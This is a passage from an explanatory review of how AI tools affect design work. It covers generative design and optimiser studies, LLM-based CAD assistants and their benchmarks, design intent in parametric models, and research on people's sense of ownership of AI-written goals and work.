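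Saadi and Yang call this constraint-driven design. The designer spends less time imagining the product and more time describing the conditions it must meet. One interviewee changed the inputs 37 times before being satisfied. Working this way changes how the designer frames the problem but not necessarily the goal, since an engineer can describe the same bracket as a shape or as a set of conditions.

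Several interviewees had aims that the tools couldn't accept. One wanted more weight at the outside of a part than at the centre, to increase its moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned). The designer couldn't specify this in the tool, so they moved the material by hand. Another wanted a part that would survive being shaken and thrown off a building. The software only accepted steady loads, so the designer entered six separate loads for each hole to approximate rough treatment.

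Some interviewees also turned down results that scored well. One chose a less efficient part because it would be easier to make. Another rejected a design that would have saved a lot of weight because it looked like bad machining, and picked one that "just looks really cool". These designers had standards that the software didn't measure, and the experience to apply them to the finished results.

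An architectural designer said that it is easy to lose sight of the people who will use an object when thinking about optimisation. In the designer's project, the best-performing shape was so narrow that people would be scared of it, which the designer noticed because they said so.

The most likely goal shift in these interviews was in style. One designer generated a part, cut it in half, mirrored it and fed it back in as a starting shape to exaggerate its organic look. The original result had been simpler, and the new version "felt right". The designer may have acquired a taste for that look from the software. But Saadi and Yang didn't record what the interviewees wanted beforehand, and another interviewee wanted the same look to show off the company's new technology.

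One experiment suggests that designers using generative tools may not always neglect aims without numbers. In the experiment, reported in Saadi's doctoral thesis, *Generative Design Tools* (2024), 34 people did two design tasks, one with generative design and one without, with the same measurable and aesthetic objectives in both. Designs made with the tools varied more in appearance. Participants said they could concentrate on the aesthetic objectives because they had left the measurable one to the software. *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives in generative design* (Saadi, Chong and Yang, 2024) likewise suggests that the tools free designers' attention for whatever the software leaves out.

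The designs made with the tools did worse on the measurable objective, even though participants had left that objective to the software, which was meant to handle it well. The researchers had also told everyone to pursue the aesthetic objectives, so these were harder to forget than an unstated wish for easy servicing.

### A score that designers had to beat

Designers in Saadi and Yang's interviews could reject the lightest part if they disliked it, but designers at a Japanese online advertising company had less freedom. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them for *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, about a system the researchers call AdScoreAI. It gives each advertisement a single score predicting how well it will perform, using measures such as how often people click. By 2024 its developers had trained it on about 100,000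 advertisements.

The company required each new advertisement to score higher than the best performer in the current campaign. Designers called such a score a "win" and had to keep revising until they got one. They usually submitted about nine designs a day, which left around 50 minutes for each.

The company had made the score's criterion a rule, so it determined what designers could submit. Many designers used the score to judge effectiveness and decided the visual finish themselves. One found some high-scoring designs effective but ugly, so the score had not replaced that designer's taste. Another, among the most experienced, never accepted this division because they thought effectiveness and appearance were inseparable. This designer had lost all trust in the system after it gave a high score to a picture of the Earth exploding in a campaign aimed at women.

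Other comments suggest deeper changes. Designers used to begin with a finished advertisement in mind, but one said they now start "without imagining the goal" and select by score at each step. Another said that choosing materials by personal preference "defeated the purpose of using AI". A third rarely disagreed with the scores any more and explained this as accepting the system's objective view while sometimes still thinking differently, so this designer's own criteria may not have changed.

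The company wanted clicks and sales before it had AdScoreAI, so the system didn't introduce that goal. It replaced designers' guesses about what would work with predictions, which were sometimes wrong. One designer pointed out that advertisements that score above the benchmark don't always perform above it in use.

Repeated revision could make this worse. Suppose an advertisement is no better than the benchmark, but errors in the prediction give each small variant a 10% chance of a winning score. If the errors are independent, a designer who tries ten variants has a 65% chance of at least one win. Similar variants would probably share many of the same errors, which would lower that figure, but a designer who keeps revising until a variant wins is still more likely to end up with a lucky score. Ten of the 12 designers complained about the time these adjustments took, and one admitted using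 "non-essential strategies" to win when time was short.

The interviews probably understate the conflict, because designers who hated the system may have left and most of the researchers worked for the company that developed it. The study also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the rule. A designer who was free to ignore the score might have found it useful without feeling this pressure.

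### Bayesian optimisation

Topology optimisation works because a computer can calculate how a bracket bends. For many designs, no formula predicts how well a version will work, so someone has to try it. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good designs in few trials.

A Bayesian optimiser has two parts. A surrogate model uses the trials so far to predict how well each untested design will do and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then uses those predictions to choose the next trial. One simple version adds the predicted score and the uncertainty. Suppose design P has a predicted score of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and design Q has 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.30. Their totals are 0.75 and 0.80, so the optimiser tries Q next, even though Q's predicted score is lower. If Q does badly, the trial still provides data that the surrogate model can use to predict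 how similar designs will do.

With two objectives, there may be no single best design. A design is Pareto optimal if no other available design is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. All three pump brackets are Pareto optimal, because each is either lighter or quicker to service when compared with each of the others. A bracket that weighed 0.95 kg and took 50 minutes to service would not be, because C is both lighter and quicker to service.

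An optimiser can look for designs that extend this set of best trade-offs. Suppose it has found two designs, one scoring 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for accuracy, the other 0.5 and 0.6. If we plot them on a graph, draw a rectangle from zero to each point and count the overlap once, the rectangles cover an area of 0.36. A new design at 0.7 and 0.5 would raise the area to 0.42, so it is worth having even though it isn't the best on either objective. The optimiser tries the design with the largest expected gain in area, but somebody still has to decide how much speed to give up for accuracy.

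### Forty designers and a virtual hand

*Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) tested how it feels to design with an optimiser. The researchers asked 40 novice designers, mostly master's students, to improve a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. Near the body, the virtual hand follows the real one. Beyond a certain distance, it moves further than the real hand, so the user can touch objects beyond arm's reach.

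The designers could vary four settings: the distance at which the extra reach begins, its strength, and the timing and strength of a vibration that signals a touch. The two objectives were to reach targets quickly and to avoid overshooting them. A formal test of a design consisted of 36 reaches.

Twenty designers, chosen at random, worked on their own. They adjusted the settings with sliders, tried designs informally, ran formal tests when they wanted to, and had up to an hour to settle on three designs. The other twenty worked with a Bayesian optimiser, which chose 40 designs, the first ten at random. Each designer had to test all 40 and then pick three from the Pareto optimal ones. On average, only 3.3 designs were Pareto optimal, so the designers had little choice.

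| Average result | Working alone | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time to reach a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 |
| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Expressiveness rating | 44.9 | 23.0 |
| Mental demand rating | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Effort rating | 24.9 | 13.7 |

The optimiser group's designs were significantly more accurate, but the small difference in speed was not significant. Designers in this group felt much less agency and ownership, and found the process less demanding but also less expressive and less supportive of creativity. The groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their designs or how confident they were in them.

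The people working alone tried nearly seven times as many designs as the optimiser group but explored less of the range of possible settings. When Chan and colleagues divided that range into regions, the optimiser group's designs fell into about 1.5 times as many of them. Several people working alone said they had spent most of their time fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues conclude that the optimiser reduces fixation. It widened the search, but the designers using it didn't choose what to try, so their own ideas could have been just as narrow.

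Practice may explain some of the gain in accuracy. The designers tested the final designs themselves, and by then those in the optimiser group had made 1,440 reaches in formal tests, compared with about 450 for those working alone. Those working alone had also practised in informal trials, so the real gap in practice was smaller than that.

The researchers chose both objectives, so the experiment can't show that the optimiser changed anyone's goals. But some designers had wishes they couldn't express. One said "I knew what I wanted", but never got the smaller gap between the vibration and the touch that they had hoped for. Another felt that the result didn't "reflect who I am". Two didn't feel responsible for the outcome because the AI had taken the lead.

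### Optimisers that designers can steer

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to give designers more control. A designer could tell the optimiser which direction to try next, such as a smaller gap. The optimiser could also make suggestions only when the designer asks or has spent too long on a well-explored area. It could label its proposals, so that a designer who gets a bad one knows the optimiser was testing an uncertain area. Several participants had thought that the AI was broken or that their own poor performance had confused it.

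Designers could also control how widely the optimiser explores. Chan and colleagues note that another research group has already tried this. In their own experiment, though, nobody could steer the optimiser, so the results don't show how much agency these changes would restore or how much they would reduce accuracy.

Other tools already allow some steering. A starting shape in Fusion influences the result, and Oh and colleagues' wheels were stiffer or closer to the reference design depending on the weight given to each aim. Most of these controls affect where the optimiser searches or how it balances existing objectives. A designer who discovers halfway through that arm fatigue matters more than speed would also need to change what the optimiser measures.

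### What explicit objectives can expose

Having to state an aim as a number can also improve it. "Easy to service" is so vague that a colleague can't tell whether a bracket satisfies it, but a mechanic can dispute "under 60 minutes" before anyone makes the part. Fourati and colleagues would call this refining the target. The engineer may find that she and the mechanic had different targets in mind.

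In Saadi and Yang's interviews, one designer looked at early results and realised that some of the forces were missing from the setup. Another discovered that a single minimum thickness was determining the whole design, because it stopped the optimiser from making anything lighter. Once designers know that, they can ask whether the limit is necessary. Some interviewees ran a study with no loads to see how the parts could connect, and then designed the product by hand.

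Explicit objectives can also help people stick to aims they already have. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, the brief asked for both speed and accuracy, but designers working alone tended to favour speed at the expense of accuracy. One admitted concentrating on speed while fine-tuning. The optimiser gave due weight to accuracy in every trial.

This benefit covers only aims that someone has entered or whose absence shows in the results. An engineer may notice that a load is missing because a strut looks too thin to carry it. But bracket B looks sound on screen, so she won't learn that it adds 45 minutes to every service unless she thinks to ask.

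## CAD assistants that fill in what the designer left open

An optimiser won't run until the engineer has entered loads and an objective, but a CAD assistant built on a language model will accept almost any sentence. If she asks for a plate with a hole in it, the assistant produces one and supplies everything she didn't mention, including how the plate will behave when somebody changes it later.

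### One plate, built two ways

Suppose a plate is 80 mm wide and has a hole in the middle. An engineer could model it in CAD by constraining the hole to stay halfway between the sides, or by fixing it 40 mm from the left edge. The two models look identical. If someone widens the plate to 120 mm by moving the right edge, the centred hole shifts to 60 mm from the left edge, while the fixed hole stays at 40 mm, 20 mm off centre.

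The two models differ in their CAD design intent. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes Otey and colleagues' description of design intent as a model's "anticipated behavior when altered". The term can be confusing, because an altered model behaves in some definite way whether or not anyone anticipated it.

The engineer would want the centred hole if the plate has to hang level from a bolt, and the fixed hole if it has to line up with a bolt in a neighbouring part. Often she won't have thought about which she wants, because she has no plans to widen the plate.

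### From a sentence to a part

Suppose the engineer with the pump asks for "an L-shaped bracket, 80 mm wide, with four holes for 8 mm bolts". Systems differ in how they work, but they all have to make choices that she didn't make:

1. Interpretation. She may want two holes in each leg of the L, or all four in the leg against the wall.
2. Missing dimensions. The system picks the thickness, the length of each leg, the positions of the holes and how much wider than the bolts to make them.
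3. Relationships. It settles how features depend on one another, such as whether both legs always have the same thickness.
4. Operations. The system writes program code or CAD commands, which have to identify the surfaces they apply to. A command might put the holes in "the highest face", for example. If she later adds a taller block, a different face is the highest and the holes may end up there.
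5. Geometry. The CAD software computes the solid from the commands. Most of this is automatic, but the system may have chosen to approximate a curved surface with flat strips.
6. Checks. Some systems inspect the result and revise it. They can check it against the request, but the request didn't mention that a mechanic has to reach the pump.

Ram and colleagues would call most of this autonomous completion. *ExpConCAD* (2026), for example, describes a system that fills in unstated spatial constraints from a memory of earlier CAD cases. This is sensible, since most new brackets are similar to earlier ones. But its developers didn't study how to validate or delete the cases in the memory, and they note that cases showing the same pattern can differ in quality. The system could therefore repeat poor design choices from old files in new ones.

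An assistant can instead ask the designer about what is missing. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) trains an agent that either accepts a request as it stands or replies with a single message of targeted questions, then writes a corrected specification from the answers. The reasoning is that users find it hard to specify every dimension of a complex part but easy to supply a few when asked. This gives some of the choices back to the engineer, but the agent still chooses which gaps to ask about. For example, it might ask how thick the bracket should be but not what happens when someone widens it.

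### What GPT-6 Astra can build

*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 cases from engineering practice, covering six kinds of CAD task. The model could run code, use CAD tools, and inspect and revise its own work. The researchers then checked the results separately. In the table, a "valid solid" is a closed shape whose surfaces don't cut through themselves.

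| Task | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what kind of part a model shows | 12 | All correct |
| Find the holes, slots and other machined features | 6 | 3 fully correct |
| Build parts from engineering drawings | 8 | 6 had only valid solids; 1 of the 3 multi-part cases fitted together |
| Build parts from text | 12 | All met the listed requirements; 11 had only valid solids |
| Build parts from pictures | 6 | All had valid solids, with errors in scale and local detail |
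| Rebuild a plain shape as an editable model | 11 | 6 had only valid solids; 4 of those passed all ten test edits |

The text cases are closest to the engineer's request. Six described a shape, while the other six described only what the design had to do. One of the second six asked for an air-powered gripper that could hold a 1 kg workpiece without damaging its surface. The reference design used linkages to move the fingers. GPT-6 chose a rack and pinion in a wide frame, and its gripper met all nine listed requirements. This would be a good result for an engineer with no preference about the mechanism, although she might have to design the rest of the machine around the wide frame.

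The failures tended to involve requirements too obvious for anyone to list. Another gripper met all 12 of its listed requirements, but nothing fastened the motor shaft to the gear it was supposed to turn. An impeller met all ten of its listed requirements despite a gap between the main blades and the hub. These are cases of intent drift, since anyone who asks for a motorised gripper wants the motor to drive it.

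Zou and colleagues also removed everything but the overall dimensions from four drawings, to test what happens when a drawing leaves more open. GPT-6 still reproduced a simple bracket well. The bracket even came out better than it had from the complete drawing, because the earlier version had left out some holes. But the parts of a sliding assembly no longer fitted together, though they had when the drawing was complete. The researchers compared single runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

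The researchers tested editing on the six rebuilt models that had only valid solids, changing one dimension at a time, ten times for each model. Of the 60 changes, 52 (87%) worked. In one failure, the holes in a housing didn't update when it was made deeper, so the new material closed them. The success rate applies mainly to simple parts, because five of the six models were simple and none of the complex ones qualified.

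The system was also slow, taking between 23 minutes and more than three hours on the text cases. An engineer who has waited an hour for a bracket may be reluctant to ask for a revision over a default she only mildly dislikes.

A larger benchmark, *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), instead tests how well AI systems match a required shape and dimensions. It compared 13 systems on 100 tasks in the program FreeCAD. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, had an average score of 61%, which is not the share of tasks it solved. It averaged 85% on the 40 tasks that started from a drawing, which implies about 45% on the 60 that started from text, if every task counts equally.

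However, some of those text requests leave very little open; one describes a plate using 86 named dimensions. The benchmark therefore measures how well systems follow a detailed specification more than what they choose when a request is short. Chen, Xia and Mao caution that passing their checks doesn't guarantee that a model will behave properly under every later change.

### Teaching a model to add constraints

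Most CAD parts start from a flat drawing called a sketch. Until someone adds constraints, the shapes in it are free to move. A circle, for instance, has three degrees of freedom: horizontal position, vertical position and size. A sketch is fully constrained when its dimensions and constraints leave nothing free, so changing one number has a predictable effect on the rest.

Casey and colleagues at Autodesk took an existing AI model that adds constraints to sketches and trained it further using Fusion's constraint solver, which works out where each line and point has to go. They rewarded the model for fully constraining lines and points, and penalized it for adding constraints that contradicted one another or distorted the drawing.

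The original model fully constrained 8.9% of sketches. Extra training on good examples raised this to 34%, and the best method using solver feedback raised it to 93%. In 84% of cases, the best method fully constrained the sketch and also kept it solvable, with no excess constraints or large distortions.

Both versions of the steel plate could pass this test, because the centred hole and the hole 40 mm from the edge each have a definite position. The solver has no information about which one the engineer would prefer. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that solver feedback is only a proxy for design intent, and leave designers' explicit preferences to future work. They also excluded symmetry constraints to simplify the task, although symmetry is a natural way to keep a hole centred.

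Only about 8% of the sketches in the original training data, which people had made in the CAD program Onshape, were fully constrained. Some of those people were probably in a hurry, while others may have left a line loose because they hadn't decided where it should go. A system trained to constrain everything will finish the sketch in both cases. The designer can still change the numbers afterwards, but she may not notice that there was a choice to make.

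### "Make this part stronger"

Assistants also edit existing parts, and some requests leave much more open than others. Sun and Sha (2026), in *LLM4CAD-Editor*, trained a language model on edit requests at three levels. They measured the result by overlap, which is the volume shared by the edited and target parts divided by the total volume they cover. If each part has a volume of 100 and they share 83, they cover 117 in total, so the overlap is about 0.71. They also counted how many modelling operations someone would have to add, remove or replace to match the target.

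| Level of request | Example | Average overlap | Operations to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Change the height of a block | 0.935 | 0.18 |
| Operation | Replace a rounded edge with a bevelled one | 0.871 | 0.58 |
| Functional | Make this part stronger | 0.708 | 2.86 |

The lower scores for functional requests don't necessarily mean the edits were worse. An assistant could make a bracket stronger by thickening it or adding a rib, but each request in the data has only one target. If the target is a thicker bracket, a rib scores lower even if it works just as well. The choice could still matter a great deal to the engineer, since thickening adds mass and a rib might block a mechanic's wrench.

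To get around this problem, Sun and Sha had another AI model rate the functional edits, and it gave 82% of them the top mark. (They report an average rating of 4.375 out of 5, but their own breakdown of the ratings implies at least 4.7.) An AI model had also written the requests, by describing changes a program had made at random. None of the requests came from a person who wanted a stronger part, so the ratings can't show whether the edits would have satisfied one.

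*A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (Cheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes DIP-CAD, a system that builds an editable part from a picture, one operation at a time. To preserve the relationships between features, it gives edges and faces ID numbers so that the AI model can attach each new feature to a specific edge or face. If the model attaches a rib to the base of a part, for example, the rib stays attached when someone lowers the base.

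Cheng and colleagues report that DIP-CAD improved overlap on two test sets by 11.1% and 5.6%. When they made every extruded feature 10% deeper, the improvements were 7.0% and 4.2%. This is closer to a test of design intent than comparing finished shapes, because it shows what happens after a change. But it covers only one kind of change, and a picture of the steel plate wouldn't show whether the hole should stay centred, so DIP-CAD has to infer that from how parts usually behave.

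### A chair with an unfinished back

*From XR Sketches to CAD* (Qi, 2026) considers what software should do with an incomplete idea. In its example, a designer sketches a chair in virtual reality. The wobbly rail and one short leg are mistakes, the curved armrests are deliberate, and the backrest is only a few strokes, which the designer hasn't settled on yet. Software that tidies up everything would fix the mistakes but also straighten the armrests and add a flat backrest.

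The straight armrests would be intent drift, because the designer wanted curves. The flat backrest doesn't contradict anything the designer wanted, but if the designer likes it and decides the whole chair should be plain, the software's guess has helped produce a new goal.

Qi proposes that researchers assess such systems in three ways:

- Intent preservation: how often the system keeps the features the designer chose and corrects known mistakes, and whether it completes open parts without approval.
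- Constraint recovery: whether the finished model changes as the designer expects when someone edits it.
- Correction effort: how much work the designer spends undoing unwanted changes, with the effort of answering the system's questions included.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. One of its untested predictions is that designers will spend less effort overall if the assistant asks about an ambiguous sketch before changing it.

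Correction effort is low when the system guesses what the designer wanted, but also when the designer comes to accept the flat backrest or can't be bothered to change it. Qi recommends that datasets separate what designers originally intended from what they decided later, because the finished CAD model can't show the difference.

### Choosing gears with a copilot

*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (Ataei, Matejka and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study at Autodesk in which people accepted or rejected an AI system's choices. The researchers asked ten people with at least three years of design experience to find the cheapest set of wind turbine gears that would give a speed ratio and an output position within set ranges. Each person spent ten minutes with each of two versions of the system, and the researchers varied which came first.

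In Explore mode, the person entered target values and the system generated many complete designs to compare. In Copilot mode, the person built one design part by part, while the system ranked suggestions for the next gear and where to put it.

In Explore mode, nobody's first batch of designs included one that met the requirements, and most people then changed their target values. Nobody changed them in Copilot mode. Ataei and colleagues compare the changes in Explore mode to the way designers reformulate a problem, and suggest that Copilot mode may draw attention away from this. They add that people may have run out of time, since most finished only one or two designs in Copilot mode.

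The changed targets are weak evidence that participants' goals changed. One participant noticed that the designs kept overshooting in one direction and entered a lower number to compensate. The brief still required the same output position, and nothing suggests that the participant had stopped wanting to meet it.

In Copilot mode, some people took whatever the system ranked highest. One who knew little about gears said, "I am going to trust the AI". One of the two experienced gear designers also followed the top suggestions, and became frustrated when the system rated every placement as equally likely. But even with little time to think, that designer passed over a top suggestion at another point because it seemed needlessly complicated, and another participant rejected one as too expensive.

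Half the participants said that Copilot mode gave them more control, though one of them called it "the illusion of more control". Seven of the ten would choose it for daily work. One person met all the requirements in Copilot mode, compared with three in Explore mode, but these numbers are too small to show that either mode works better.

A designer can choose the top gear without adopting a new aim. The participant who trusted the AI may have wanted the cheapest design throughout and had no opinion about individual gears. The researchers supplied the goal and the session lasted an hour, so the study couldn't show whether anyone came to prefer, say, compact designs because the system kept suggesting them.

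### Whether defaults become aims

Most of the CAD research above tests whether a model matches a request or a reference design. Those tests can detect a hole in the wrong place, but they can't detect whether an engineer has come to want the hole where the assistant put it. None of these studies reports how often engineers look at a default and change it. Gmeiner and colleagues' study describes a designer who accepted unfamiliar milling settings, but one case can't show how often this happens.

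Research on related software has a similar gap. *AI for Better UX in Computer-Aided Engineering* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2025) reviews work up to March 2025 on AI in engineering simulation software. Papers often claimed that AI made the software better for users, but none of the nine that met the review's standards included a user evaluation to support this. Material from software companies generally lacked such evidence too.

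Counting the defaults that engineers review would help, but an engineer can review a default carefully and still adopt it as her own aim. Researchers could test for this with the steel plate by giving engineers the same request and randomly assigning half of them a model with a centred hole and half a model with the hole fixed at 40 mm. A few days later, without showing anyone the model, they would ask where the hole should go if the plate became 120 mm wide. If the answers tended to match the versions people had received, the default would have shaped what they wanted. If both groups mostly wanted the hole centred, many of the engineers given the fixed hole had probably not noticed that it was fixed.

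A default can also affect people who never used the assistant. In an ordinary CAD file, the 40 mm the assistant chose looks the same as the 80 mm the engineer specified. A colleague who widens the plate a year later may assume someone had a good reason for the 40 mm and design the next part around it.

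## Sense of ownership and memory of who had the idea

The engineer who asked for the plate may do no better than her colleague a year later. She may remember the plate well but forget that the 40 mm came from the assistant. That would be a failure of source memory, which is memory of where an idea came from. She may also feel that the plate isn't really hers. That is a lack of psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it.

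People may put less work into a goal that doesn't feel like theirs, and an engineer who has forgotten that a goal came from software has one less reason to question it. Her sense of ownership could also be strong even if she wrongly remembers thinking of the goal herself.

### Three routes to ownership

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory by Pierce and colleagues to goals written by AI. According to the theory, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, investing themselves in it and getting to know it closely. A designer who develops a chair by hand usually does all three, and AI help can interfere with each.

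Designers feel less in control when the software makes the decisions. The designers in Chan and colleagues' experiment felt less ownership when an optimiser chose what they tested. The order of the work may also matter. In a first study of *Dreamcrafter* (2025), a tool for editing 3D scenes, people felt more in control of the AI when they sculpted an object themselves before the AI styled it.

A designer who types one sentence and gets a finished chair has little self-investment in it, because she has put in little time or thought. She also has less close knowledge of the chair if she can't explain it. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) quote someone who had built a program with AI, didn't understand much of the code, and said, "I wouldn't consider this my work at all". This person expected to be annoyed if they ever had to fix the program.

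These effects of AI help aren't inevitable. A designer who spends an afternoon arguing with an AI assistant about a backrest may know that backrest better than one she copied from her last chair.

### Goals written by a language model

Chi and colleagues recruited 470 American adults in early 2026 who had not yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about their past year. One randomly chosen group then read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three for themselves. For the other group, the language model GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals based on what each person had written, and the person retyped them word for word.

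| Measure | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals | Size of gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |

The last column gives Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For ownership, the averages differ by 2.03 points and the spread is about 1.47, so *d* is about 1.38. Researchers usually call a *d* above 0.8 large. *d* for quality is so high partly because the AI's goals all scored about the same. Another AI model did the scoring, but human raters who checked 90 of the goals also found a very large gap.

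Two weeks later, 332 of the participants reported whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. People also remembered their own goals more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines that could have helped people remember them. People's sense of ownership of the AI's goals had barely changed over the two weeks, at 4.2 out of 7.

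Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that giving people finished goals leads them to report doing less to pursue them. It is weaker evidence about why, because the AI chose the goals as well as wording them, whereas people writing their own could pick things they already meant to do. Chi and colleagues think the retyping made their test conservative because it evened out the effort, but copying someone else's words may also have reminded people that the words weren't theirs.

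### How much of the effect runs through ownership

Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether lower ownership explained the other losses. This method splits an effect into a part that runs through some third factor and a part that doesn't:

total effect = *a* × *b* + direct effect.

AI authorship lowers ownership by 2.03 points. The published results imply that, among goals with the same kind of author, commitment is about 0.64 points higher for each extra point of ownership. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.3 points, so ownership accounts for roughly 85% of the 1.52-point gap in commitment.

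Ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the gaps in commitment, importance and confidence. A share above 100% means the AI's goals would have rated slightly higher if people had felt equal ownership of both sets of goals. The quality of the goals explained none of the gap in these ratings. Ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on action, and the margin of error for that estimate nearly reaches zero.

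The high percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals but not how much ownership people felt. Someone who already meant to take up swimming would probably both feel that the goal was hers and be committed to it, and the analysis would count her commitment as an effect of ownership. People also rated ownership and commitment in the same session and in similar terms, which could have strengthened the link between the two ratings. The result for action avoids this second problem because people acted later.

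The drop in commitment explained by a weaker sense of ownership was about 55% larger for people with low general confidence in their abilities than for people with high confidence. Chi and colleagues point out that people who doubt themselves may also be the most likely to ask AI for help with their goals.

### Personal goals and design briefs

Ownership could matter less for a design brief than for a New Year's goal. A client and a deadline will make an engineer finish a bracket whether or not the brief feels like hers, whereas nobody makes a person take up swimming. Designers also routinely take on other people's goals. And a personal goal expresses who someone wants to become, which a design brief rarely does.

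Chi and colleagues contrast personal goals with emails, which are finished once someone sends them. A design goal falls between the two. A bracket, for example, eventually goes to the workshop, but until then the goal has to guide hundreds of small decisions. An engineer who doesn't feel that "easy to service" is her own aim may drop it as soon as it adds 100 grams to the part.

In Chi and colleagues' experiment, people received complete goals and knew that an AI had written them. They rated their own authorship at 36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The closest counterpart in design is probably Geheeb and colleagues' tool for rewriting a game's pillars. A team that lets a language model write its pillars could get clearer ones but defend them less firmly when a tempting feature contradicts them. This is a guess based on Chi and colleagues' result. Most design tools work differently,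 more often supplying a picture or a dimension and leaving the designer to work out what she wants.

### What designers expected and what experiments found

Main and Grierson (2020), in *Guru, Partner, or Pencil Sharpener?*, asked 46 designers how using an AI tool would affect their sense of ownership over the outcome. They counted 55 answers, so some designers apparently gave more than one:

| Answer | Count |
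|---|---|
| It would be a collaboration with the AI | 26 |
| The outcome would still be my own | 18 |
| I would feel ownership only if I had modified the AI's output | 6 |
| The AI would have ownership | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

Main and Grierson conclude that designers don't see a problem with ownership. One designer explained that design is much more collaborative than art. But collaboration can also mean that the designer owns only part of the result. The question was also hypothetical, since few designers in 2020 had worked with software that could produce a finished picture from a sentence.

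People who used AI have tended to feel less ownership of their work. Guo and colleagues found this among people who developed ideas with a chatbot. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result among 55 computer science students who had half an hour for three short programming tasks. Students with ChatGPT averaged 89%, and those with only web search averaged 69%. But the ChatGPT group considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% for the web search group. Right after the session, 14 of the 29 students with ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

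These averages combine very different ways of working. About half the ChatGPT group pasted in the instructions and accepted the answer, while the rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check it. Bergh and colleagues didn't compare how much ownership these two groups felt, which would have shown more directly whether doing the work preserves that feeling.

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) looked at creative work more broadly. In its first two studies, 201 Americans and 250 Britons each described one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They felt less authentic when making the work with AI, rating their authenticity at about 5 out of 7 on average, compared with just over 6 for the work they made alone. They also agreed less with statements such as "This creation reflects who I am" about the AI-assisted work. Guilt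 and shame were higher for that work, but low for both.

Feeling that a work reflects oneself is similar to feeling ownership of it, but not the same. The participants also chose which works to make with AI. The works made with and without AI were similar in type, and most in both groups were unpaid, but people may have chosen to make the projects they cared about most without AI.

### Owning what one could not have made alone

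People can feel ownership of work they might not have been able to do without AI. In August 2026, Wei and colleagues asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that didn't. They received 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy users of AI in their own professional networks. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task that felt like their own without AI, compared with 63% for the other task.

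Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw. One had given up writing children's books because they had no way to get the pictures in their head onto the page. With AI they could finally produce the illustrations, and they felt the results were very much theirs. The three routes to ownership can explain this. These writers decided what each picture should show, had cared about the stories for years and knew them thoroughly, while the AI supplied only the drawing.

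The cases show that people can feel ownership of work they needed help with. The percentages don't show that needing help increases ownership, because many of the disowned tasks were routine emails and lookups that people could easily have done but didn't want to do. Approving the AI's work often wasn't enough to create a sense of ownership. One respondent who had reviewed everything still said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge".

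A person can feel strong ownership of a work even if their goal changed while making it. Someone who can't draw may begin with only a vague idea of how the fox in a story should look and adopt the first appealing fox the AI produces. She would still feel that the book was hers. Another of Wei and colleagues' respondents said that a bad result "helped me understand what I didn't want". The AI's output had helped this person work out a goal, and they felt more ownership because the AI had failed so badly.

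### Private feelings and public claims

People's private sense of owning a text can differ from the authorship they declare in public. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 people, in which participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI had written for them, but refrained from publicly declaring the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

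A made-up example shows how designers' sense of ownership can fall while false claims of authorship rise. Suppose a studio's designers write 100 product descriptions a year, sign them all and rate their sense of ownership at 6 out of 7. The next year, an AI assistant writes 60 of the descriptions. The designers rate those at 3 and the other 40 still at 6, so the average falls to 4.2. If they sign 50 of the assistant's 60 descriptions as sole author, false claims rise from zero to 50.

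Wei and colleagues' survey suggests some reasons people don't disclose that they used AI. Respondents worried that a simple "made with AI" label would wipe out credit for the work they had done, and one would have been ashamed to admit using the tools. Whether they would tell anyone depended on the audience and the norms of their workplace. Some were careful about mentioning AI even when they were proud of the work.

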